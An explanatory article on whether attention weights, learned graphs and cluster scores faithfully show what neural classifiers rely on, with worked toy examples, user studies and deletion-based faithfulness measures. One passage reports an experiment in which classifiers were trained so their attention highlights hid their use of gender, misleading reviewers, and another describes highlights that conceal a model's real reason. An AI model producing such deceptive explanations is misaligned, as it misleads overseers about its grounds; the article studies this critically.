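# Do attention weights and learned graphs show what a neural classifier relies on?

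## What are attention weights, learned graphs and cluster scores, and how are they read as explanations?

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a film review as positive or negative, a tissue slide as cancerous or healthy, or a set of sensor readings as normal operation or one of several faults. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Training adjusts the numbers in that chain, called parameters, until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples as closely as possible. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and there are usually far too many parameters for anyone to work it out by reading them.

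Some classifiers also compute, while producing an answer, a set of numbers that people can read. There may be one number per word of the review, one per patch of the slide, or one per pair of sensors, and the network uses each number as a weight in a sum. Developers and researchers often show these numbers beside a prediction as the reasons for it. Whether the numbers support that reading has long been disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the network uses them.

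Neural networks work on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector that stands for a word, an image patch or a node of a graph at some stage of the computation is called its representation, or embedding. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and after the division 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A softmax output is never exactly zero, and it depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Classifiers apply softmax at the end to turn class scores into probabilities, while the attention mechanism applies it partway through the computation.

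### Attention pooling

A neural text classifier produces one vector for each word in a review, but its last step needs a single vector of fixed length, however long the review is. Pooling combines the word vectors into one. The simplest method is to average them, which counts every word equally. Attention pooling instead takes a weighted average, using weights that the network computes.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes how text classifiers usually use attention. An encoder reads the words and produces a vector h_t for each position t. A small scoring network turns each h_t into a single number, its score. If the task involves a question or a second text, the score also depends on a vector for that text, called the query. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights α_t, which give the pooled vector h_α = Σ α_t h_t. An output layer multiplies h_α by a vector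 of trained parameters, θ, and converts the result into a probability. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes attention more generally. A query and a set of keys produce scores, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights apply to a set of values. In attention pooling, the vectors h_t serve as both keys and values.

Take a review of three words, "film superb overlong". Suppose the scoring network gives the words attention scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives roughly 6, 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Now for the output layer. Multiplying the weighted average by θ comes to the same thing as multiplying each word's vector by θ first and averaging afterwards:

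θ · h_α = Σ α_t (θ · h_t)

Each word therefore has its own word score, θ · h_t, which is the score the whole review would get if that word had all the weight. Suppose the word scores are 0.2, 3.0 and −1.0.

| Word | Attention score | Attention weight | Word score | Weight × word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| superb | 1.10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| overlong | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
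| Sum | | 1.0 | | 0.92 |

The summed score is 0.92. With two classes, the classifier can fix the score for "negative" at 0 and apply softmax to both scores, which gives "positive" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.92), or about 0.715.

Attention weights are usually displayed as a heatmap, with a darker background behind the words of the review that have larger weights. Here "superb" contributes 0.90 of the 0.92, but "film" would be darkest, so a reader would naturally conclude that "film" did most to make the review positive. Jain and Wallace print a heatmap of a real negative review in which the word "waste" stands out. They caution against building "just-so stories" on such heatmaps, though they remark that it is tempting to conclude that "waste" is largely responsible for the classification.

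The toy classifier treats the vector at "film" as belonging to that word alone, but a real encoder mixes information between positions before any attention weight is applied. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give an example in which the vector at "movie" is 80% built from that word and 20% from "the" and "good", so a heatmap that colours "movie" is showing the weight on a mixture of all three words.

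The same calculation is used for images too large to process whole. A digitised tissue slide can have billions of pixels, so developers cut it into patches, and usually only the whole slide has a label. Training on labels for collections rather than individual items is called multiple instance learning (MIL). *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) proposed attention pooling for this setting. A two-layer network scores each patch, softmax turns the scores into weights a_k, and the slide's vector is the weighted sum of the patch vectors, z = Σ a_k h_k. The weights sum to 1 so that the result does not depend on how many patches a slide has.

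The weights can be laid over the slide as a heatmap of the tissue. Ilse and colleagues want high weights to mark the "key instances", the patches that trigger the label, so that a doctor can receive regions of interest along with the diagnosis. They say this should "ideally" happen, and they limit the claim to slides with a positive label. The weights of a healthy slide also sum to 1, and once they are rescaled for display, the heatmap will have a brightest patch too, even though none of the tissue is diseased.

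### Message passing and learned graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds, people joined by friendships, or sensors joined by the influence of one on another. Its adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, and the entry A_uv is the strength of the edge between nodes u and v, or 0 if there is none.

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a vector for each node and updates all of them in rounds. In each round, the network takes the vectors of a node's neighbours, transforms them with trained parameters, multiplies each by the weight of its link and adds them up. It then combines the sum with the node's own vector. Researchers call this message passing. If a node has two neighbours with transformed values 4 and 10, and the link weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the incoming sum is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. After two rounds, a node's vector also contains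 information from its neighbours' neighbours, and each further round extends this by one link. To classify the whole graph, a read-out step combines the node vectors into one, which goes to an output layer as before.

Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, write the link weight as c_uv and describe it as the importance of node v to node u's representation. This precise description applies to one node's vector in one round. It is easy to mistake for a claim about the prediction, which comes several steps later.

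Chemistry supplies the matrix A for a molecule, but in many other problems A is unknown and the network has to learn one. In *Graph Neural Networks with Trainable Adjacency Matrices for Fault Diagnosis*, Kovalenko, Pozdnyakov and Makarov (2022) used a simulated chemical plant with 52 measured and control variables, where the classifier must tell normal operation from 28 kinds of fault. Their simplest design sets A = ReLU(W), where W is a 52-by-52 table of initially random numbers and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training changes all 2,704 entries of W together with the rest of the model. Another design allows negative links, and an optional step keeps only the k strongest edges of each node.

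A widely copied alternative gives every node a short trainable vector and derives the links from how similar the vectors are. It comes from a forecasting model and not a classifier: Bai, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Forecasting*, wanted to avoid fixing the graph in advance by road distance. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks for FMRI analysis* carried the formula over to brain scans:

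Â = I + softmax(ReLU(E Eᵀ))

E holds the node vectors, one per row. The product E Eᵀ has an entry for each pair of nodes, which is large when their vectors point the same way. ReLU sets the negative entries to 0, softmax rescales each row to sum to 1, and the identity matrix I adds each node's own vector back in.

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks for FMRI analysis* (2022) describes the ReLU step as eliminating weak connections, but the softmax that follows gives them nonzero weight again. For example, ReLU turns a row with similarities 2, −1 and 0.5 into 2, 0 and 0.5, and softmax turns that into 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16. The link that ReLU set to zero ends up with a tenth of the row's weight. Every node therefore connects to every other, and anyone who draws the matrix as a sparse network has to choose a cut-off, which determines the links the viewer sees. Other designs produce true zeros.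 In the current standard form, as *Informative Graph Structure Learning* (2026) describes it, an auxiliary GNN computes the node vectors, each node keeps links only to the K most similar others, and the matrix and the classifier are trained jointly on the class labels.

What a matrix could explain also depends on whether it changes from one input to the next. In the designs of Kovalenko and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues, the trained matrix is the same for every input, so it could at best describe the model's general behaviour, which Bibal and colleagues call a global explanation, as opposed to a local explanation of one decision. *FBNetGen* (Kan, Cui and colleagues, 2022) computes a separate graph for each person from that person's brain scan, as A = h_A h_Aᵀ, where h_A is the softmax of the encoded signals from each brain region. Such a matrix could in principle explain a single prediction.

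Attention and learned graphs are closely related. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, each position takes a weighted average over all positions. Bronstein and colleagues point out that these weights are in effect a "soft adjacency matrix" over a graph with every possible edge. The resemblance is especially close for tabular data, where the number of columns is fixed and the attention map therefore has the same shape for every row. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) treats this map as a stand-in for the adjacency matrix between columns.

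Researchers display a learned graph either as a network diagram, with thicker lines for stronger links, or as a square heatmap with nodes along both sides. The picture suggests that the model reached its answer by combining the strongly linked nodes, and often also that those nodes are connected in reality. Kan and colleagues, who trained their model to predict gender from scans, show an average of the learned graphs as a heatmap of connections between brain regions. They call the graphs interpretable because the prominent regions agree with earlier findings in neuroscience. However, their training objective includes terms that push graphs of the same class to be alike and graphs of different classes to differ, so some of the contrast between the sexes in such graphs results from the objective.

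### Cluster pooling

The read-out step of a GNN can simply average all the nodes, but that throws away any larger structure, such as the functional groups in a molecule. Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*, proposed to condense the graph in stages, a method they named DiffPool. At each stage one GNN computes the node vectors, which form the rows of a matrix X. A second GNN computes an assignment matrix S with a row per node and a column per cluster. Softmax acts on each row, so a node's memberships sum to 1. Two products then give the smaller graph:

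pooled features = Sᵀ X

pooled graph = Sᵀ A S

Three nodes in a chain, a–b–c, are enough to see what these do. Let their values be 1, 2 and 5, and let their memberships in two clusters be (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The first cluster receives 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.0, and the second receives 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.0. The strength of the link between the clusters is a sum over the original edges, each multiplied by the memberships at its two ends. The edge a–b contributes 0.26 and b–c contributes 0.74, for a total of 1.0. The network treats the two clusters as nodes of a new graph, runs further rounds of message passing, and pools again. At the last stage every remaining cluster goes into a single one with membership 1, and the resulting vector goes to the classifier. (Other pooling methods give each node one score and keep only the nodes that score highest.)

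Ying and colleagues display the clusters by colouring each node according to the cluster it belongs to most strongly. On graphs of scientific collaboration, the colours match tightly connected groups. Ying and colleagues conclude that the method captures the graph's community structure even when only the classification objective shapes the clusters. A viewer can easily go further and suppose that the classifier decides by recognising those communities.

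The colouring doesn't show how evenly a node is split between clusters, so a split of 0.51 to 0.49 looks the same as one of 0.99 to 0.01. DiffPool reduces this problem with a training term that pushes each row of S towards a single cluster. Another term rewards putting linked nodes together. Ying and colleagues report clearer clusters with this term, but that would be expected whether or not the classifier needs the clusters. They also observed the method grouping nodes that aren't connected to each other, because S depends on a node's features and surroundings, and distant nodes can be alike in both.

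### Plausible, faithful, true of the world

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches what they expect. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating the two after finding that most published work did not specify which one it was evaluating, and some of it confused them.

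Wiegreffe and Pinter give an example in which the plausible explanation is not the faithful one. A system that predicts rain might explain its forecast by atmospheric pressure and cloud formations, or by the anger of the god of thunder. If the system really bases its forecasts on the god, the second explanation is faithful even though it is absurd, and the sensible first one is false. The designer needs the faithful explanation because it shows what to repair. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, which has higher stakes, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, because nothing about it would lead the judge to doubt it.

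Attention maps are usually less extreme cases. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a sentiment classifier with high weights on emotionally charged words. That map looks plausible, but we don't know whether it is faithful until someone changes part of the model and measures the effect. A map can also be neither plausible nor faithful. In the toy review, the heatmap that is darkest on "film" looks odd to a reader and also misidentifies the source of the score.

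Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short enough to read must leave out some of what the model does, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. They also hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility. There is less agreement on how to measure faithfulness. Researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

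A line between two brain regions in a learned graph may mean that the classifier combines their signals or that the regions interact in the brain, and either can be true without the other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this difference between the model and the world with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Researchers can compute these values by either breaking or keeping the correlations between inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index correctly got no credit when the correlations were broken, since the model never received it, but got some when they were kept because it correlates with the inputs the model did receive.

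Chen and colleagues recommend the first way for an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know how the bank's model works. They prefer the second for a biologist who wants to know which genes govern a leukaemia patient's response to a drug. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the second way identified more of those 40 than the first.

A classifier can predict well from a link that is not real, for instance where two variables rise and fall together because of a third. A learned graph that includes this link describes the model accurately but not the world. The matrix may also match reality while the classifier gets its answer another way, such as from each node's own vector. Dubbeldam and colleagues explain that a match should not be expected by default, because the training objective usually rewards correct predictions and contains nothing about the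 graph. When they generated tables from known graphs and trained models on them, the learned graphs recovered the true edges little better than chance. Of the nine earlier methods they reviewed, eight had only pictures to support their learned maps, and several were presented with the comment that the linked columns sounded related, which is evidence only of plausibility.

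## What does it show when an explanation convinces a human reviewer?

Researchers who propose a new way of explaining a classifier have to show that its explanations are good. The easiest way is to show some to people, or to compare them with explanations that people have written or marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where XAI means explainable AI, cites a review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any of the review's other eleven criteria. Other researchers offer no numbers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a common practice of printing a few examples, possibly cherry-picked, that look reasonable.

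### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human reviewers cannot judge whether an explanation matches what a model did. To do so, they would have to know what the model did, and then they would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to "gold" explanations, the words or image regions that human annotators mark as the reasons for a label. Annotators mark what would lead *them* to the label, so overlap with their marks measures how closely an explanation resembles human reasoning. Gold explanations are especially unsuitable when the classifier is wrong, because they justify the correct label, not the one the classifier gave.

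Agreement with a gold explanation is a crude measure even of plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which concerns the explanations language models write of their own answers, points out that an ambiguous task can have several valid explanations, while the usual score compares a model's explanation with only one.

A reviewer's disapproval is just as hard to interpret. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, consider a sentiment classifier whose explanation highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome". The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may really use "the" and "a" because of some accident in its training data, in which case the explanation has exposed a fault. The reviewer cannot tell which is true from the heatmap alone.

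A reviewer's approval can also show nothing about what the classifier relies on. An edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph, doesn't use the classifier at all. Its output can still look like an explanation, since the outline of a bird is roughly what people expect a bird classifier to use. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives edge detectors as an example of a plausible "explanation" unrelated to how the model predicts.

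Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should not be judged by people's opinions of an explanation, and also not by whether the explanation helps them make better decisions. To show why the second test fails, they imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would be more inclined to accept predictions that came with the nicer-looking heatmaps, so they would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in any prediction.

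Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, ran a small experiment in which reviewers were misled. Their classifiers read short biographies and separated surgeons from other physicians, using data in which most surgeons were men. Accuracy was about 96%, and about three points lower without the gender words, so the classifiers used gender. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each of three models, with the attention weights shown as highlights, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured what drove the model's predictions.

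| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Rating of the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Training that penalised attention to gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Training that pushed the weights away from the ordinary model's | 0% | 1.00 |

The third model usually put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word, and the students distrusted it. The second kept its attention on sensible words such as "medicine", and they trusted it almost as much as the ordinary model. Three participants are too few to estimate how often reviewers would be fooled, but one clear case is enough to show that a reviewer's approval doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful.

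If people can't judge faithfulness, researchers need tests that leave human opinion out. Jacovi and Goldberg objected in 2020 that researchers mostly used such tests to find a case where a method fails and then declare the method unfaithful. Since every readable explanation fails somewhere, that standard rejects everything. They want a graded measure instead. Attention might then count as faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs within a task but not for another, and a user could rely on it where it works. They left open how to define the measure and how much faithfulness is enough. The amount needed surely differs between a developer looking for bugs and a judge setting bail.

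### How readers supply the meaning

How people interpret a heatmap depends on more than the weights it displays, as Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They coloured the words of 150 review sentences at random, presented the colours as the explanation of a sentiment classifier, and asked 50 crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word was "to the model". The participants only had to read the importance off the colour. Their 7,500 ratings did follow the colour, but short words got lower ratings than their colour warranted, and words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ones, as if the participants were adding their own view of what matters in a review. Replacing the colours with bars removed the effect of word length.

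In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found the length effect again with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the colour of one word changes how people read the next. With random colours, a dark "New" would tend to raise the rating of a moderately coloured "York", because people read the two as a unit, while a dark but unrelated neighbour tended to lower it. The pattern differed somewhat when the colours came from a real attribution method. Distortions like these would affect even a perfectly faithful heatmap.

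Learned graphs leave even more for the reader to interpret, because an edge between two named variables doesn't show how they are related. If a table has columns for age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, a reviewer could explain afterwards whichever of the six possible edges training happened to strengthen. Blood pressure and waist circumference both rise with age, and income grows over a career. Poorer people may have worse diets and more stress, which would explain the edges from income to waist circumference and blood pressure. Excess weight also raises blood pressure.

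Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they explain why the brain is organised as it is. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* calls such explanations "just-so stories" and notes that they are hard to refute, since a defender can usually present contrary evidence as a trade-off with some other goal. The learned graphs did little better than chance on the simulated tables of Dubbeldam and colleagues, so a reviewer who explained a strong edge by some relation between the columns would have been explaining noise.

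A reviewer's approval of an edge is informative only if the reviewer would have rejected some others. Researchers could check this by mixing random edges in with the learned ones and not telling the reviewer which are which. Even if the reviewer preferred the learned edges, that would show only that the graph agrees with what people believe about the variables, not that the classifier uses those edges.

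Reviewers may reject the wrong parts of an explanation. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), people who used an interface for diabetes risk trusted it less when its output contradicted their ideas of how the risk factors should behave. A reviewer who judges a learned graph this way will accept the edges they expect and doubt the surprising ones. If the classifier has learned something wrong, its developer most needs to see those surprising edges.

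### Two user studies of attention displays

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) asked five medical experts to sort research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomised trial. Each expert labelled 200 articles with the help of XLNet, a transformer that did this task very well, with an average F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines precision and recall). The interface showed the model's predicted label and its probability. It also marked the words of the abstract according to the last layer's attention weights, averaged over its attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights. The marking was a coloured background, darker text or a bar under each word, and a control condition left the text plain.

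On average, the experts rated the predicted probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness for every type of article. Average ratings for the highlighted words peaked at around 3. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. All the displays used the same model's weights, so the gap between those two ratings must come from the presentation and not from faithfulness.

The study is good evidence that these experts found little use for this kind of display. It doesn't show whether the weights were faithful, because Carvallo and colleagues never changed the model or its input to see what the predictions depended on. Faithful weights could get the same low ratings if the classifier used words that doctors don't look for. The experts may also have had little need for explanations of a model that was nearly always right.

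Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested something closer to understanding. They divided 180 people with no background in machine learning into nine groups and showed them how an image classifier labelled photographs of birds. Eight groups also saw explanations, each group from a different method. Participants then predicted whether the classifier would label each image correctly. "Justified positive trust" was the share of correctly classified images that a participant expected to be correct, and "justified negative trust" was the share of misclassified images that they expected to be wrong. The reliance score combined the two.

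The five groups that saw heatmaps did not differ significantly from the group that saw no explanation. Explanations in terms of concepts such as stripes did significantly better than the heatmaps, as did explanations that showed how the image would have to change to get a different label. On a scale from 0 to 9, average ratings of usefulness were between 1.5 and 2.1 for the heatmaps and between 6.1 and 7.4 for the three alternatives.

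The paper's title is broader than its evidence supports. The classifier was VGG-16, an image network with no attention mechanism, and the "attention" maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, which estimate the importance of image regions after the fact. The study therefore has no direct bearing on learned attention weights. Akula and Zhu also assumed, based on earlier work on images, that such maps are faithful, and asked whether they help people. With about twenty people in a group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result does suggest that a heatmap may be faithful and still not help people predict a model's mistakes, the reverse of the imaginary system with the punctuation marks.

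### Should explanations be plausible as well?

An explanation that nobody can follow is useless, however accurate. For example, a printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, as Lyu and colleagues observe. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) calls plausibility a prerequisite for understanding an explanation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) allows less fidelity to the algorithm in return for explanations that fit what users already know. The users it describes wanted concrete examples tied to patient care and never asked how the algorithm works. The paper acknowledges that this flexibility risks inaccurate explanations. That is a serious problem for someone who has to decide whether to trust the model.

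Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, treat how readers interpret an explanation as important, without making plausibility the goal. They examine text classifiers in which one network, the selector, picks out some words and a second, the predictor, assigns the label from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else.

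But suppose a reviewer is "disappointed" that a film about the history of Iran is so short. If the selector has learned that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, it may classify this one as negative for that reason but pass only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then outputs "negative", and the reader sees a sensible highlight that conceals the real reason. The positions of the selected words could also encode the label. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from the positions alone. It was right on 69% of film reviews for one system and 54% for another, against 50% by chance. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

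They call the missing property aligned faithfulness, which means that what people infer from the explanation about the model's procedure matches the actual procedure. Readers may take a highlight as a summary, meaning that the model decided from these words, or as evidence, meaning that these words support a decision already made. The two-network design doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct. They propose predicting from the whole text first, then selecting words, and then verifying that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. This justifies reading the highlight as evidence, but the original decision may still have depended on other words.

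They explicitly reject plausibility as a solution. A reader wants to understand the decision, but a system designed to give convincing explanations will also give them for its mistakes.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues against using plausibility even to choose among methods that are already faithful. One reason is that people can understand an implausible explanation. If a classifier labels an insect as a bee and the heatmap covers a flower, the reader may be puzzled, but adding a caption that says the model used the flower makes the explanation clear and exposes a fault in the model.

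Another reason is that an explanation may persuade a reviewer to accept the model's prediction. In a study the paper draws on, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then with a model's prediction and heatmap. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The ratings averaged 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. The paper concludes that plausible heatmaps make doctors more likely to accept a prediction. That may be true, but doctors might also rate a heatmap higher because they had already reached the same diagnosis as the model. The paper's statistical adjustment doesn't account for this, only for how easy each scan was.

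The argument about accuracy doesn't depend on those data. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and the doctor either accepts the model's prediction or decides alone. If heatmaps are equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, and the doctor accepts 70% of each, the pair is right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of cases. This weighted average can't exceed the higher of the two accuracies. More convincing heatmaps would only move it closer to 90%, the model's accuracy without a doctor.

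Now suppose the doctor accepts 95% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, and is 80% accurate on the rest. Together, the doctor and the model are then about 94% accurate, better than either alone. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* therefore argues that explanations should be convincing when the prediction is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. Existing methods do this only weakly. Across 16 of them on a tumour-grading task, plausibility had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 with prediction quality. Even with a perfect correlation, the doctor would learn only when to accept a prediction, not how the model arrived at it.

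## How can we test whether an explanation is faithful?

Nearly all faithfulness tests that don't rely on human opinion work by changing something and measuring how the prediction responds. Researchers can change the input, the weights inside a trained model, or the training. Deleting a word from a review shows whether the classifier's output depends on that word. Replacing the attention weights while keeping the words shows whether the output depends on those weights. Training a new classifier with some inputs missing or the weights held fixed shows what a classifier needs to learn the task, but the original may have learned it differently.

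### Deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the most widely used measures for text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each label. Overlap with those marks measures plausibility. The two faithfulness scores compare the model only with itself. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text x, let r be the highlighted words, and let x \ r be the text without them:

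comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness measures whether the highlighted words were necessary for the prediction, and a high value means they were. The sufficiency score is confusing because a *low* value means the words were sufficient. Both scores are calculated for the class the model predicted, so they also work when the prediction is wrong. Attention gives every word some weight, so researchers have to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words that people had marked in each dataset.

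The toy review "film superb overlong" is short enough to try every deletion. After each one, softmax in effect divides the remaining attention weights by their total so that they sum to 1 again. Deleting "film", for instance, changes the other two weights from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25.

| Words left | Attention weights | Summed score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| film, superb, overlong | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.715 |
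| superb, overlong | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| film, overlong | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.507 |
| film, superb | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.756 |
| film | 1 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
| superb | 1 | 3.00 | 0.953 |
| overlong | 1 | −1.00 | 0.269 |

Suppose the explanation is the most attended word, "film". Deleting it raises the probability from 0.715 to 0.881, so its comprehensiveness is −0.166. The probability rises because "film" takes 60% of the attention weight, which dilutes "superb", even though the word score of "film" is slightly above zero. The output therefore depends quite strongly on "film", but in the opposite direction from what a reader of the heatmap would suppose.

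Keeping only "film" gives 0.550, a sufficiency score of 0.165. With two classes, 0.5 favors neither, so "film" alone provides almost no evidence for either label. Deleting "superb" gives 0.507, which removes nearly all of the classifier's confidence in the positive label (comprehensiveness 0.208). "Superb" alone gives 0.953, higher than the full review. By both measures, "superb" is a much better explanation than "film".

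The result for "film" also depends on how the experimenter deletes it. If the experimenter replaces its vector with zeros and leaves the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score falls to 0.80 and the probability to 0.690. "Film" then seems to support the prediction a little, because its contribution of 0.12 is lost and no weight passes to "superb".

### Deleting parts of a graph

Researchers who work on graphs use the same two differences under other names. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines them for a graph G and an explanation R, which may consist of nodes, edges or node features. Here f is the probability of the class originally predicted, and both scores are averages over many graphs:

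Fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G \ R)

Fidelity− = f(G) − f(R)

High Fidelity+ indicates necessity, and low Fidelity− indicates sufficiency. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula that combines them into a "characterization score":

2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−)

An explanation with a Fidelity+ of 0.6 and a Fidelity− of 0.1 scores 0.72. One with a Fidelity+ of 0.1 and a Fidelity− of 0 scores only 0.18, because perfect sufficiency doesn't make up for low necessity.

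Both fidelities also have an accuracy version, which records only whether the predicted label changes. This version can reverse the conclusion that the probabilities support, as it does in the toy review. There, "film" alone still gives "positive", by 0.550 to 0.450, so "film" counts as fully sufficient. Deleting "superb" also leaves the label at "positive", by 0.507 to 0.493, so "superb" counts as unnecessary.

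An explanation can also score well just by being large. *Zorro* (2021) points out that highlighting the complete input achieves the maximum Fidelity+. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* therefore recommends comparing methods at equal sparsity, which is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. At a sparsity of 0.7, each method highlights 30% of the graph.

Even then, the scores mean little without a random baseline. In the survey's tests, marking 30% of the edges at random gave a Fidelity+ of 0.12 on a dataset of molecules but 0.49 on a synthetic dataset called BA-2Motifs. A score of 0.45 would therefore be well above the random baseline on the molecules but below it on BA-2Motifs.

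Later measures mostly differ in what they remove or replace. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether they estimate necessity or sufficiency and by how they change the graph. Some, as in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), delete edges at random instead of deleting the whole explanation or everything outside it. Another keeps the explanation and replaces the rest of the graph with the corresponding part of a different graph. Azzolin and colleagues' sufficiency measure, EST, allows all these kinds of change.

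### Deleting in order of importance

A single cut-off wastes most of the information in a heatmap, which ranks every part of the input. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, made use of the whole ranking. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours one after another, starting with the one the heatmap ranked highest. After each replacement they recorded the classifier's score for the class. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall steeply at the start. They summarised the fall as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

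AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)], for k = 0 to L

Here x⁰ is the original image, xᵏ is the image after k replacements, and the result is averaged over all images. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of each image, and compared the result with that of replacing squares in random order. DeYoung and colleagues adapted the measure to text by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Other researchers delete the *least* important parts first and expect the prediction to stay the same.

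In the toy review, attention ranks "film" first and "superb" second. The probability falls by 0 with no words deleted, by −0.166 (a rise) without "film", and by 0.446 without either word, so the AOPC is 0.093. Deleting "superb" first gives 0.218. The average over all orders is 0.042, so attention scores higher than a random ranking does on average, but only because it ranks "overlong" last.

Serrano and Smith instead counted how many important words they had to erase before the decision changed. That count can't distinguish the two rankings of the toy review, because the decision turns negative after two deletions with either one.

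### Comparing attention with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace deleted one word at a time, a procedure called leave-one-out, and compared the changes in the model's prediction with the attention weights. They measured each change by the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, the TVD equals the size of the change in either probability. In the toy review, the TVD is 0.166 for deleting "film", 0.208 for "superb" and 0.041 for "overlong".

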